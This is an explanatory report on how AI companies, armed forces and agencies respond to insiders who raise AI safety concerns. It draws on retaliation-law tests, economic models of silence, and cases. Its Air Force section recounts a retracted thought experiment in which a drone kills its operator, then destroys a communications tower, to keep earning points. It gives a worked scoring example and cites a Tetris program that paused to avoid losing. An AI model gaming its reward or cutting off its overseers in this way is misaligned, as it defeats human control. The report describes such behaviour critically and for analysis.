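# How institutions respond when insiders publicly voice AI safety concerns

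## Who speaks, through which channels, and how an institution can respond

People who work on AI in companies, armed forces and government agencies sometimes say publicly that a system, or the way their employer builds or uses it, is dangerous. Some employers have agreed. Others have explained the statement away, pressed the speaker to withdraw it, or fired the speaker. Colleagues watch these reactions, and those who later find a hazard will judge from them how reporting it could hurt them and whether anyone will act on the report.

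Insiders are important to AI safety because outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies. A company knows how a model behaved in testing before the public can use it, and may never publish the worst results. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy paper, bases its case for protecting staff on this gap in knowledge.

### Insiders and their concerns

An insider is a current or recent employee, officer or official who knows about an institution's AI work from the inside. Most known whistleblowers are insiders. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 prominent cases from 15 industries, and at least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported.

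Institutions differ in whom their policies cover. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, agents and contract workers. Where European Union law requires it, the company also protects former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers may have to build extra reporting channels to cover contractors and third parties.

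Safety researchers are an awkward case because finding hazards is their job. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders, warns in a 2026 guide to legislation that US states protect "duty speech", meaning speech that is part of one's job, unevenly. AIWI notes that an employer can therefore argue that a researcher who reported a dangerous model was doing routine work and isn't protected for it.

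The concerns themselves fall into four groups:

- Loss of control. Jacob Coxon, who quit the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).
- Misuse. Safety staff at Elon Musk's companies X and xAI repeatedly warned management that their AI tools could help people make child sexual abuse material, according to former employees whose accounts appear in AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, a collection of press disclosures.
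- Unreliable systems in weapons or public services. A former Pentagon contracting official said in 2025 that xAI's $200 million defence contract had lacked the typical vetting; weeks before the deployment discussions, AIWI adds, xAI's chatbot Grok had produced antisemitic content.
- Harm to users. An anonymous Meta employee was behind the disclosure of a 200-page internal document that allowed chatbots to engage children "romantically or sensually".

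Outsiders can check some of these concerns more easily than others, and that affects how an employer can answer. Meta confirmed that its document existed, and could say little else once reporters had it. An employer has far more room to respond to a forecast about loss of control, because it can call the forecast speculation without contradicting any fact.

### The ladder of channels

*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* groups the possible recipients of a disclosure as the employer, a government body or the public. Five ordered levels are more useful for analyzing cases, because speaking to a manager and writing to the board are both "internal" but carry very different risks. OpenAI's policy gives an example for each level.

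1. The line manager, or an ordinary working meeting. OpenAI tells staff that this is often the best place for an AI safety concern, because judging one takes a lot of context.
2. An internal hotline or compliance office. OpenAI opened a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, the Integrity Line, in April 2024.
3. The board. At OpenAI the compliance team, working with experts on the subject, decides whether a safety concern goes up to senior leadership, an internal advisory group or the board's safety committee.
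4. A regulator or legislature. OpenAI's staff may report to an outside authority, Congress included, without telling the company first. Coxon, who had already left Anthropic, was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin.
5. The press and the public. OpenAI names media leaks among its examples of misconduct. It mentions protection for public disclosure only in its terms for the EU, and there only in limited circumstances, for instance when nobody took appropriate action on an earlier report or when the danger to the public is imminent.

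"Internal reporting" refers to the bottom three rungs, and "public voice" refers to the top one. Testimony at an open hearing is both a report to a legislature and a public statement.

Outside evaluators are hard to classify as either an internal or an external channel. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies, lists an independent third party as a possible recipient of reports, alongside managers, lawyers and board members. But a company may also invite an evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to examine its work. A manager may then see a researcher's briefing to METR as a leak, even if the researcher considers it internal business.

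Insiders do not always work through the channels in order. Half of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker made their first report outside their organisation, and at least 83% had gone outside by their last. But the six named technology insiders whose cases AIWI documented used internal channels first. One of them, Shane Jones of Microsoft, was worried that the company's image generator produced violent and sexualised pictures. He raised his concerns internally, then went to the Federal Trade Commission, the Senate and the public.

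Some insiders who skip internal channels may not know they exist, or may not trust them. In *Call on AI companies*, an appeal to firms to publish their whistleblowing policies, one insider says they are poorly informed about their company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them.

### Six ways to respond

Most discussion of these cases focuses on retraction, reframing, discipline and endorsement. Institutions can also respond with silence or reorganisation, which are easier to miss because neither produces a statement a journalist can quote.

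| Response | What happens | Why it is hard to read from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | The speaker withdraws or corrects the statement, by choice or under pressure | An honest correction and a forced one can use the same words |
| Reframing | The institution leaves the speaker alone but changes what others take the statement to mean | The new reading may be the accurate one |
| Discipline | The institution reprimands, suspends or dismisses the speaker, or removes duties or access | The speaker may also have broken a rule |
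| Endorsement | The institution or its leaders say publicly that the concern is right | Agreement is cheap if nothing else changes |
| Silence | The institution gives no answer | Managers may be ignoring the hazard or quietly repairing it |
| Reorganisation | The institution dissolves, merges or moves the speaker's team | Employers restructure for many reasons |

The best-known retraction is that of a US Air Force colonel who in 2023 described a simulated drone attacking its own operator and then withdrew the account. Institutions may also respond with silence, for more than one reason. At xAI, by AIWI's account, nobody acted on the safety team's internal warnings. When the physicist Hugh DeWitt publicly criticised the managers of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, they mostly left him alone. Martin and Rifkin (2004), in *The dynamics of employee dissent*, attribute this to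 DeWitt's standing outside the laboratory, which meant that an attack would have drawn more attention to his criticism.

An institution could respond to insiders' concerns by reorganising their team. OpenAI created its seven-person Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and dissolved it in February 2026, and the team's leader became "chief futurist". AIWI mentions no earlier complaint from the team, so the dissolution should not count as a response to one. But a team that had complained could be dissolved in the same way, and its members would have no reprimand to contest.

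An institution can fix a problem without saying that the insider who raised it was right. Microsoft updated some safety features of its image generator after Jones spoke, and Meta revised its chatbot rules.

An institution can respond to the same case in several ways, at once or in sequence. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google, lost her job in 2020 after executives blocked a paper on the risks of AI. AIWI credits the same case with helping to bring about Google's responsible AI unit. The case therefore involved both discipline and restructuring, and an account that mentioned only the new unit might suggest that Google welcomed the criticism.

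This classification can be compared with Brian Martin's older list of five methods that wrongdoers use to dampen outrage: cover-up, reinterpretation, official channels, intimidation or bribery, and devaluation, which means discrediting the speaker. *When whistleblower retaliation backfires* (Kenny and Gaffney, 2025) applies the list to whistleblowers. Reinterpretation is close to reframing, and intimidation overlaps with discipline and with retraction under pressure. Martin's list has no place for endorsement. He built it from cases of injustice, where the organisation was in the wrong and wanted to hide it. It is often unclear who is right about an AI hazard, and a scheme that assumes guilt would misdescribe an employer that honestly disagrees.

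Devaluation is the only method on Martin's list without a clear counterpart among the six responses. An employer that keeps someone in their job but disparages them to reporters is still targeting the speaker, so "reframing" is too mild a word. The disparagement is retaliation if it is a response to the concern they raised.

### Telling retaliation from ordinary discipline

Employers sometimes have good grounds to discipline a person who has also raised a concern. Martin and Rifkin acknowledge that some disclosures are false and damaging, and that managers are tempted to suppress all of them, even though some of the employees turn out to be correct. Retaliation is harm done to an employee *because* the employee raised a concern, so identifying it depends on the employer's motive, which is rarely written down.

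The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces many US whistleblower laws, instructs its investigators to infer an employer's motive by testing every defence for pretext, a stated reason that conceals the real one. The evidence they look for is much the same as that listed in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidance on retaliation.

Timing comes first because it is the easiest to establish. A short gap between the report and the punishment is suspicious, especially if nothing happened in between that would justify the punishment by itself. The gap is measured from when the employer learns of the report, because a manager who neither knew nor suspected that someone had spoken cannot have punished them for it. But if a supervisor who resented the report recommended the dismissal, OSHA counts that supervisor's knowledge and motive against the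 executive who signed it, even if the executive did not know about the report.

Timing alone does little to prove retaliation, since an employee can raise a concern and then break a serious rule soon afterward. So investigators check whether colleagues who committed the same infraction without raising a concern received the same penalty. OSHA asks for particular care with vague rules, such as "work carefully", because an employer can find almost anyone in breach of them when it wants to.

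Investigators also examine the employer's written reasons for acting against the employee. They check whether the alleged misconduct took place, what the employer did when it first found out, and whether it followed its own handbook. If the employer tolerated a lapse for months and acted only after the employee spoke, it would need to explain the timing. An employer that sincerely believed a mistaken account of the facts is in a better position than one that invented it.

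Finally, a company's explanation for a dismissal should stay the same. If the company cites poor performance in the dismissal letter, a security breach to the press and a restructuring to the investigator, the changes are evidence of pretext.

Under many of the statutes that OSHA enforces, a retaliation complaint can succeed even when the employer's stated reason for its decision is true, if the employee's report also contributed to that decision. How far these laws cover AI staff is a separate question.

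These tests were made for factories, railways and trucking firms, and they work less well in an AI laboratory. Teams are small, so a comparable colleague may not exist. The act that raises the concern may also be the act that the employer calls misconduct. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called mishandling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

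It is even harder to test whether milder penalties are retaliatory. OSHA counts transfers and changed duties as possible retaliation, and asks whether the new post brings less interesting work or fewer chances of promotion. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes reduced responsibilities and deliberate isolation but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". That exclusion is reasonable, but a resentful manager could use it to disguise retaliation. One insider quoted in *Call on AI companies* expected that using official channels would lead to subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

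### What the case record leaves out

Nearly everything known about individual cases comes from concerns that became public. This leaves out hazards that a manager quietly fixed after someone reported them, as well as hazards that nobody reported.

Suppose that at each of two institutions, 100people each notice a different hazard. At the first, all 100 report what they noticed, managers fix 98 of the problems, and the two people whose problems remain go to the press. At the second, fear keeps 90 people quiet, managers ignore the other ten, and two of those ten go to the press. Both institutions now have two public cases. An institution with no public cases might be the best in the industry at fixing problems, or the one where people are most afraid to speak. Public cases leave out the problems that were fixed, which makes institutions look worse than they are, and the hazards that people were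 afraid to report, which makes them look better, so no simple adjustment can correct for both.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that they drew their 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers, so every case was famous and every disclosure had succeeded. Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation. Kenny and Gaffney cite a Transparency International figure of about one in five among workers who speak out. The two figures come from different populations and probably use different definitions, but one would expect a gap this wide if cases become famous partly because the employer retaliated.

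The same caution applies to AIWI's finding that all six of its named cases led to some change at the company. AIWI chose them from more than 70 cases that it reviewed, using public sources, and warnings that changed nothing are less likely to appear in such sources.

AIWI counted 16 anonymous disclosures about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, compared with six named cases in nearly a decade. An employer cannot discipline a person it has not identified, so almost everything known about discipline comes from the minority who gave their names. Employers do try to identify the others. In one of AIWI's 16 cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, email and documents, and fed it news articles to work out who had seen the leaked information.

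## What theory predicts about institutions and the staff who watch them

Because so much is missing from the case record, it helps to predict how an institution would respond to a critic if it followed its interests, and what colleagues would conclude from the response. Economists and organisational researchers have models for both, but they did not build them for AI. The models' predictions also conflict on some points, such as whether it helps reporting when staff can easily find another job.

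### Leaving or complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman asked what members and customers do when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and press for change, which he called voice. Exit is usually easy, because a customer can switch brands without explaining why. Voice takes effort and works only if someone listens. People therefore tend to complain when leaving is hard, or when they think a complaint has a decent chance of working.

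Easy exit can weaken voice because it gives people an alternative to arguing. It also tends to remove the best critics first, since the people who care most about quality are often the quickest to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with it. The customers who would have complained loudest had switched to trucks, and public money covered the lost revenue. An AI company could lose its critics in the same way. A researcher with offers from rivals has less reason to spend a year arguing with managers, and once the most worried people have left, a manager who surveys the remaining staff will find them fairly content.

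A threat to leave puts pressure on an employer only if the person could leave and the employer would miss them. By this reasoning, a company is more likely to listen to a researcher it can't replace than to a contractor. An officer who owes the army several more years can't back a complaint with a threat to quit. Hirschman's third term, loyalty, is the attachment that keeps people in place long enough to try voice, or complaining, before they leave.

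Hirschman also saw that exit is incomplete when the organisation affects everyone. Unlike a customer who stops buying a shoddy product, someone who quits an AI company over a danger to the public is still exposed to that danger, and so still has a reason to speak.

Insiders who stay can also lose influence. Hirschman discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who doubted the Vietnam War but kept their posts. Their colleagues gave them a recognised role as in-house dissenters, which made their objections predictable and easy to discount. A safety team could similarly attend every meeting without influencing the decision.

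### How a workforce falls silent

Hirschman mostly described individual choices, but people at work also learn from each other whether to speak. In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) used the term for workplaces where employees widely withhold information about potential problems. In a shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace this silence first to managers' fear of bad news, which feels less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. They also blame beliefs that managers rarely state: staff are out for themselves, senior managers know best, and disagreement is a sign of an unhealthy organisation. Managers who think this way ask for little feedback and attribute objections to self-interest. Employees who feel shut out then become less committed, which seems to confirm the managers' beliefs.

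Employees also share their impressions of the organisation, often based on poor information. Morrison and Milliken imagine someone who voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues decide that the dissent was the reason, the story spreads, and soon everyone believes that the organisation punishes critics, even though it may never have punished anyone. Similarly, if managers ignore a few suggestions, staff may conclude that they ignore all of them and that speaking up is futile.

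Morrison and Milliken expect silence to be more common in organisations with many levels of hierarchy, a long-serving top team or fierce competition. They expect shared beliefs about speaking up to form more easily where staff resemble one another, stay long and depend on each other's work. A military unit has many of these features. A young AI company faces fierce competition and its staff depend on each other's work, but it probably has fewer levels of hierarchy and more turnover.

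The 2000 paper is a theoretical argument with thin supporting evidence. In its interviews, 85% of working MBA students said they had at some time felt unable to raise a concern, but that is probably true of most people who have worked for a few years. Knoll, Neves and colleagues provide better evidence in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*, a study of 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations. Within teams and organisations, employees shared beliefs about whether speaking up was risky or inappropriate, and those beliefs helped to explain their motives for silence even after the researchers accounted for how open managers seemed.

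### Why a hotline can stay quiet

A company board that sincerely wants to hear about hazards may still not hear about them if managers can threaten the people who would report them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, model this with three players: a principal who can intervene, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. In an AI company these could be the board, the head of a project and an engineer. The project head can credibly threaten to retaliate against the engineer if the board intervenes.

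If the board investigates whenever it gets a report and never otherwise, every investigation reveals that someone talked. The project head can then threaten to punish the engineer specifically for reporting, and rarely has to follow through because the threat keeps the engineer quiet. A board that responds too readily to reports can therefore end up receiving none, which leaves it unable to tell safe projects from those where the engineer is afraid to report a problem.

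The remedy is to intervene in some projects where nobody has reported a problem, too. Suppose there are 100 projects, and someone has reported a problem in ten of them. If the board audits only those ten, each audit exposes a reporter. If it also audits 30% of the other 90, it carries out 37 audits, and a project head who is audited can infer only a 27% chance that someone on the project made a report. The drawback is that the board has to carry out 27 additional audits that no report prompted.

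A board could also create doubt by ignoring some reports at random, but few boards would want to ignore a report of a dangerous model. Random audits also hide little if the auditors ask about a detail that only one engineer could have known. The problem is smaller when the board can verify a report itself. An engineer who points to a failed test that others can rerun needs less trust from the board than one who describes a reckless attitude among managers.

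### When private doubts become public

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) offers an explanation of how silence can end suddenly. He wanted to explain why revolutions that later seem inevitable surprise almost everyone at the time. In September 1977, for example, the CIA judged Iran to be stable and the Shah secure, but 16 months later the Shah had fled. Kuran argues that people who dislike a government hide their views while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification.

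In Kuran's model each person weighs the social rewards of taking a side against the discomfort of misstating their own view. Let *x* be how far someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and *S* the share of people they expect to support it openly. The person sides with the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F and f are the social rewards for siding with the opposition and the government, respectively, and each rises with that side's support. N is the satisfaction of taking a position close to one's real view. As S, public support for the opposition, rises, joining the opposition becomes more rewarding and staying with the government less so, and people with milder objections switch sides. Each person who switches raises S for the next. In this chain reaction, called a preference cascade, private beliefs become public together once enough people have spoken.

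Small differences between groups can decide whether anyone joins the first person to act. In an example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people each have a threshold, the number of others who must act before they will. If the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the first person acts alone, the second follows, and eventually all 100 have joined. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person remains alone, even though the two groups hold nearly identical opinions. A lone critic at an AI company may therefore have many silent supporters or none.

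An institution that worries about a cascade has a reason to react strongly to the first person who speaks out, even over a small complaint. Punishment makes it riskier to speak second, while endorsement makes it less risky. Colleagues who agreed with Jacob Coxon after he left Anthropic may have been at the start of a cascade, or they may have worked somewhere it was safe to say such things.

A theory of surprises is hard to refute, because a long quiet period fits it as well as a sudden outburst does. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse* (2019) used computer simulations to test how Kuran's model could make cascades possible yet rare. To test the model at an AI company, checking whether people who had defended the company switched sides and described long-held doubts would be more useful than counting how many people spoke out. Kuran also assumes that no individual can noticeably affect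 the outcome. That is reasonable for a citizen among millions, but a few engineers who leave a small team together may be able to stop a project.

### What colleagues learn from one dismissal

A simple model of learning shows how much a single punishment can matter. In the model, employees report a hazard internally if the value they place on reporting exceeds the loss they expect from punishment. If a report is worth 15 units to an employee and punishment would mean a loss of 100, the employee reports when they estimate the chance of punishment at below 15%.

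The employee doesn't know q, so they start with a range of guesses. A Beta distribution is a standard way to write such guesses down. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*), and updating it is easy: add one to *a* for each punished report and one to *b* for each unpunished one. The employee starts at Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 10%, and so would report a hazard. (The figure is only an illustration, as measured retaliation rates vary a great deal.)

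Then the company punishes a colleague for reporting. The distribution becomes Beta(2, 9), its mean rises to 2/11 (about 18%), and the employee stays silent.

Now suppose the company dismissed the colleague, and the employee, having heard the explanation, thinks there is a 50% chance that the dismissal was unrelated to the report. If it was unrelated, the colleague's report went unpunished, and the distribution is Beta(1, 10), with a mean of 1/11. Averaging this with the mean of 2/11 for retaliation gives 3/22, or about 14%, so the employee would still report. More generally, if *p* is the probability that the dismissal was retaliation, the mean is (1 + *p*)/11, which is below 15% when *p* is below 65%.

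An employer can therefore preserve reporting without convincing everyone that it acted fairly, but it has to give an explanation that a retaliating employer would have struggled to give. Suppose an employee initially sees a 50% chance that the employer retaliated, and that honest employers always cite misconduct while retaliating employers do so 90% of the time. Citing misconduct then lowers the probability of retaliation only to about 47%. Suppose instead that the employer shows a warning dated before the report, which honest employers could always produce but only 20% of retaliating employers could. The probability of retaliation then falls to about 17%, and the estimate of q to under 11%. Credible, checkable reasons like this are harder to invent, and OSHA's investigators look for much the same evidence when they test for pretext.

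Honest employers can't always show staff the evidence behind a dismissal. Privacy rules may protect the dismissed person's file, and the misconduct may involve information that the company can't reveal. The company could instead show the evidence to a reviewer whom staff trust, but this helps only if staff had a say in the choice, or at least know that the company can't fire the reviewer.

The strength of the starting belief also matters. Someone who begins at Beta(10, 90) also has a mean of 10%, but it rests on far more experience, so it would take six punished reports to raise it above 15%. New employees and staff at young companies have less experience to draw on, so one ambiguous dismissal should shift their beliefs more.

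Reports that go unpunished can lower employees' estimate of the risk, if employees hear about them. After the clear punishment in the example, three unpunished reports would bring the mean back down to 2/14, just over 14%. But employees hear about dismissals more often than about reports that went well, which makes reporting look more dangerous than it is. A company could correct this by publishing how many reports it received and what happened to the people who made them.

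An institution can also silence people without changing q. If employees believe that managers are half as likely to act on a report, the report is worth 7.5 units to them instead of 15, and the limit falls to 7.5%. The employee who estimates a 10% risk now stays quiet, although nobody has been punished. A strong job market has the opposite effect. If losing the job would cost only 50 units, the limit rises to 30%. But when employees can leave easily, they can also quit instead of reporting, and theory alone doesn't settle which effect is larger.

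An employee's response also depends heavily on what the punished colleague did. If the colleague spoke to the press, the employee may decide that the case has no bearing on internal reporting and leave the estimate at 10%, or may conclude that the company dislikes bad news from any source. A company that wants employees to draw the first conclusion has to treat people who use its internal channels visibly better than those who go public.

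The model leaves out some important motives. An employee who believes that a system could kill people may report it despite a 50% risk of dismissal, because they could not bear to stay silent. Kuran's N covers part of this motive, and Hirschman later argued that the effort of voice can sometimes be a benefit to the person making it. The model also omits anger. An unfair dismissal can make colleagues more willing to speak, including some who had no concerns before.

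The model also has only one person deciding, whereas real employees consider what others will do. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) studies a potential abuser with several possible victims. When the punishment far outweighs the benefit of the crime, having harmed one person gives the abuser a reason not to harm another. A victim therefore has reason to think they are the only one, but wants to report only if others will too. In the extreme case, reports carry almost no information and crime is common. One proposed remedy is a lighter punishment for the guilty.

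The bleak result may not apply to AI hazards. A whole team often sees a dangerous test result, and each member can expect that the others saw it too. This makes a joint report easier, and joint reports are harder to punish. The point about penalties seems more likely to apply. Staff may hesitate to report a problem if doing so would end their manager's career.

### What each response costs and gains

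The institution is calculating too. The table sets out what it can expect from each of the six responses.

| Response | What the institution gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction | The story loses its main source | Staff who suspect pressure will distrust later corrections |
| Reframing | It keeps the employee and avoids a fight over punishment | The speaker, or colleagues who know the facts, may contradict it |
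| Discipline | It deters leaks and shows who is in charge | Publicity, lawsuits, lost recruits and fewer internal reports |
| Endorsement | Credit with worried staff and applicants | People ask why the work continues |
| Silence | It admits nothing and creates no new headline | Staff conclude that reporting is futile |
| Reorganisation | Objections stop without an accusation against anyone | It loses expertise, and the team may see a punishment |

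How an institution weighs these considerations depends on what it needs. One that depends on revenue should worry most about claims that could soon drive customers away. One that depends on secrecy has a reason to punish any disclosure, even a correct and useful one, so discipline for a leak is weak evidence of whether its leaders take the hazard seriously. An institution that needs to recruit has a reason to tolerate public criticism, at least while it is competing for people who care about safety. Where rank matters, a superior can lose standing if a junior turns out to be right. An agency that needs political backing has to consider how a minister or a legislative committee will react.

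Timing distorts how managers weigh the effects of disciplining staff who speak out. The benefits come quickly, because the leak stops and the manager looks firm. Much of the harm comes later, when other staff don't report hazards, and managers may never connect a hazard they missed with a dismissal two years earlier.

### Predictions by type of institution

Theory predicts that armed forces will tend to respond with retractions and reframing. Superiors influence an officer's next promotion, and the officer can't easily quit, so a private conversation may do what a company would have to fire someone to do. Public reprimands should be rare, as should public agreement from commanders, which would embarrass whoever approved the programme. The prediction is wrong if armed forces often punish or support such speakers publicly. A retraction alone doesn't confirm it, because the speaker may have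 been correcting a real mistake. It would be better to check whether the original statement was wrong and whether the retraction corrected only the errors.

Theory predicts that government agencies will respond to warnings according to their political leaders' preferences. An official who warns about a system those leaders dislike can expect praise, while one who gives the same warning about a project they favour can expect silence, a transfer or worse. A change of government can test this prediction if the technology and the warning stay roughly the same. If the agency's response also stays the same, political backing probably wasn't driving it.

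AI companies have a reason to agree with general warnings and punish specific disclosures. When an executive says that advanced AI could be catastrophic, customers have no reason to prefer a rival, because the warning applies to the rival too. The statement may also impress safety researchers the company hopes to hire. But an employee who says that a particular model failed a test gives customers and regulators a reason to act against one company. Companies are therefore likely to endorse mostly forecasts and open letters, and to discipline mostly people who reveal details.

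A more innocent explanation for the same pattern is that details are confidential more often than forecasts are. A company that sincerely cared about safety might still dismiss someone for disclosing trade secrets. The informative cases are those where an employee was specific without revealing anything confidential, or shared the details only with someone the company had cleared to receive them. If companies punish those employees too, a wish to avoid embarrassment is the more likely motive.

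Theory also predicts that companies will be gentler with people they can't easily replace, so a leading researcher should fare better than a contractor who does something similar. Equal treatment would suggest that the company was applying its rules rather than protecting its supply of talent.

The updating model predicts that colleagues will keep reporting concerns internally after a dismissal that the employer explains with evidence, and will report less after one that it doesn't explain. An employee who thinks a signed report is too risky may still send an anonymous one or go to a journalist, so leaks could increase even as internal reporting falls. Outsiders might then mistake the staff's loss of trust in their managers for greater boldness.

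## Cases in the armed forces

If the theory is right, armed forces will mostly respond to public warnings with retractions and reframing. The first case to check is Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who in 2023 withdrew his story about a drone that turned on its operator. He was then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He also commanded a test group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and worked on F-16 fighters that can fly themselves, so he was hardly an opponent of military AI. But he had warned about AI before. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was...* quotes a 2022 interview in which he called AI easy to trick and said it would be "our downfall" if people handled it badly.

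### From the London talk to the correction

- 23–24 May 2023. Hamilton spoke at a combat air summit that the Royal Aeronautical Society held in London for more than 200 delegates.
- After the summit. The Society published a long write-up. Robinson and Bridgewater, in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, covered Hamilton's talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?" They reported that in "one simulated test" a drone had attacked its operator.
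- 1 June. Excerpts were spreading on Twitter, and The Guardian (2023) reported the story as a real virtual test by the US military. Reporters asked Hamilton's test wing for an interview and heard that he was unavailable, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023).
- 2 June. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokeswoman, denied that the service had run any such simulation. The Society added a note to its write-up in which Hamilton said he "mis-spoke".
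- 5 June. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the story false (Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed...*).

The drone in Hamilton's story had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator could forbid each strike. It earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, whose vetoes kept it from earning them. When its trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

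A made-up example shows why this could happen. Suppose each of ten sites is worth one point and the operator vetoes three strikes. A drone that obeys scores 7, while one that kills the operator first scores 10. A 20-point penalty for killing the operator cuts the second score to −10, but a drone that destroys the tower instead still scores 10. These scores assume that the drone may fire when it receives no message. If every strike needs explicit approval, a drone that has cut itself off scores zero. The War Zone raised this problem at the time, asking whether the drone could have rewritten its own rules.

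### What Hamilton withdrew

Hamilton withdrew less than the headlines implied.

| Hamilton's original claim | His position after 2 June |
|---|---|
| A simulated test took place | Withdrawn: it was a "thought experiment" from outside the military |
| "We" trained the drone | Withdrawn: the Air Force had not tested armed AI in this way, even in simulation |
| A drone could behave like this | Maintained: he called the outcome plausible and said nobody needed to run the test to see that |
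| Nobody should discuss military AI without discussing ethics | Maintained: he said the example showed real-world challenges |

The Air Force's explanation differed slightly. Stefanek said the colonel's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", which puts the fault on the audience, while Hamilton took the blame himself by saying he "mis-spoke". Hamilton's version fits the evidence better, because the Society had quoted him as saying "we were training it in simulation", and it is hard to think of a context that would make those words hypothetical. The War Zone's successive updates suggest that Stefanek issued her denial first and began calling the story a thought experiment around the time Hamilton did.

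People outside the Air Force can't fully check its denial because, as Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) points out, they can't verify which simulations it has run. Full Fact also could not find out where the thought experiment came from. Still, no evidence of a real test has emerged, and the only person who described one has retracted the claim.

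Experts disagreed about the part of his account that Hamilton stood by. DefenseScoop interviewed several of them for *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled...* Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, did not think the scenario could have happened as described, and expected the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons to catch such a flaw. Paul Scharre, who had helped to write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, agreed that trained systems do surprising things, but in his experience they usually exploit a loophole in the scoring rather than knowingly turn against a controller. He cited a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before losing. He still thought the scenario was a good thought experiment, and wanted people in the military to worry about such things.

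### A needed correction or a lost warning?

There is a strong case for the correction, because newspapers had reported that an American military drone killed its operator in a test that never happened. If the Air Force had let the story stand, later warnings about AI weapons would have been easier to mock. In his own correction, Hamilton withdrew only the false claim and repeated the warning.

The Air Force did much less to preserve the warning. In the statements reporters quoted, Stefanek said the service was committed to ethical AI, but did not say whether Hamilton's scenario was plausible. When DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton in mid-June, a spokesperson replied only that the service had quickly clarified his statement after "inaccurate reporting". Shanahan called this a lost opportunity and suggested that the Air Force bring in 20 defence reporters and let Hamilton explain how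 it tests such systems.

Another Pentagon official, Michael Horowitz, who ran the office for emerging capabilities policy, did discuss the scenario. He told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment showed the department "taking safety seriously" and should increase public confidence. This positive reframing is a bit generous to the department because, by Hamilton's account, the idea came from outside the military.

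The retraction was necessary, and the Air Force's next steps did most of the harm to Hamilton's warning. The warning didn't disappear, since Stratton and Kehrt later quoted his line about ethics in The War Horse, a military news site. But people who saw only the headlines probably concluded that a colonel had made something up.

It isn't clear whether anyone pressed Hamilton to retract. He contacted the Society himself, apparently after headquarters had denied his story, and an officer in that position has little choice but to retract, even without an order.

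There is no public sign that the Air Force punished Hamilton. *Col. Tucker Hamilton* (U.S. Air Force, 2024), a captioned official photograph, shows that he still held both posts on 8 January 2024, seven months after the correction. The service's magazine also interviewed him about AI. In *At Altitude*, Eddins introduced the interview by blaming the arts and social media for public preconceptions about AI, without mentioning the drone story. Hamilton has since retired. According to The Fighter Pilot Podcast, which he now hosts, he advises technology companies and founded an educational nonprofit that runs a robotics competition. He still talks publicly about AI and ethics.

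Hamilton kept his job, which could give his colleagues some comfort. But they also saw headquarters contradict him within about a day of the story spreading and then give him no public platform to explain it, so the lesson they most likely drew was to avoid vivid examples.

### The Lavender officers

In April 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described an AI targeting system called Lavender to reporters, without giving their names. All six had served in the Gaza war and had worked with AI targeting themselves. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), published with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reports their account of how it worked:

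1. The army trained Lavender on data about known militants. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be one.
2. Officers chose a threshold, and people who scored above it became potential targets. At its peak the list had 37,000 names. On days when targets ran short, the army lowered the threshold.
3. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that 90% had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence.
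4. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That is a rough guide, because a lower threshold would bring in more errors and the army did not attack everyone on the list. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the training data included civil defence workers, which made the system more likely to pick out civilians.

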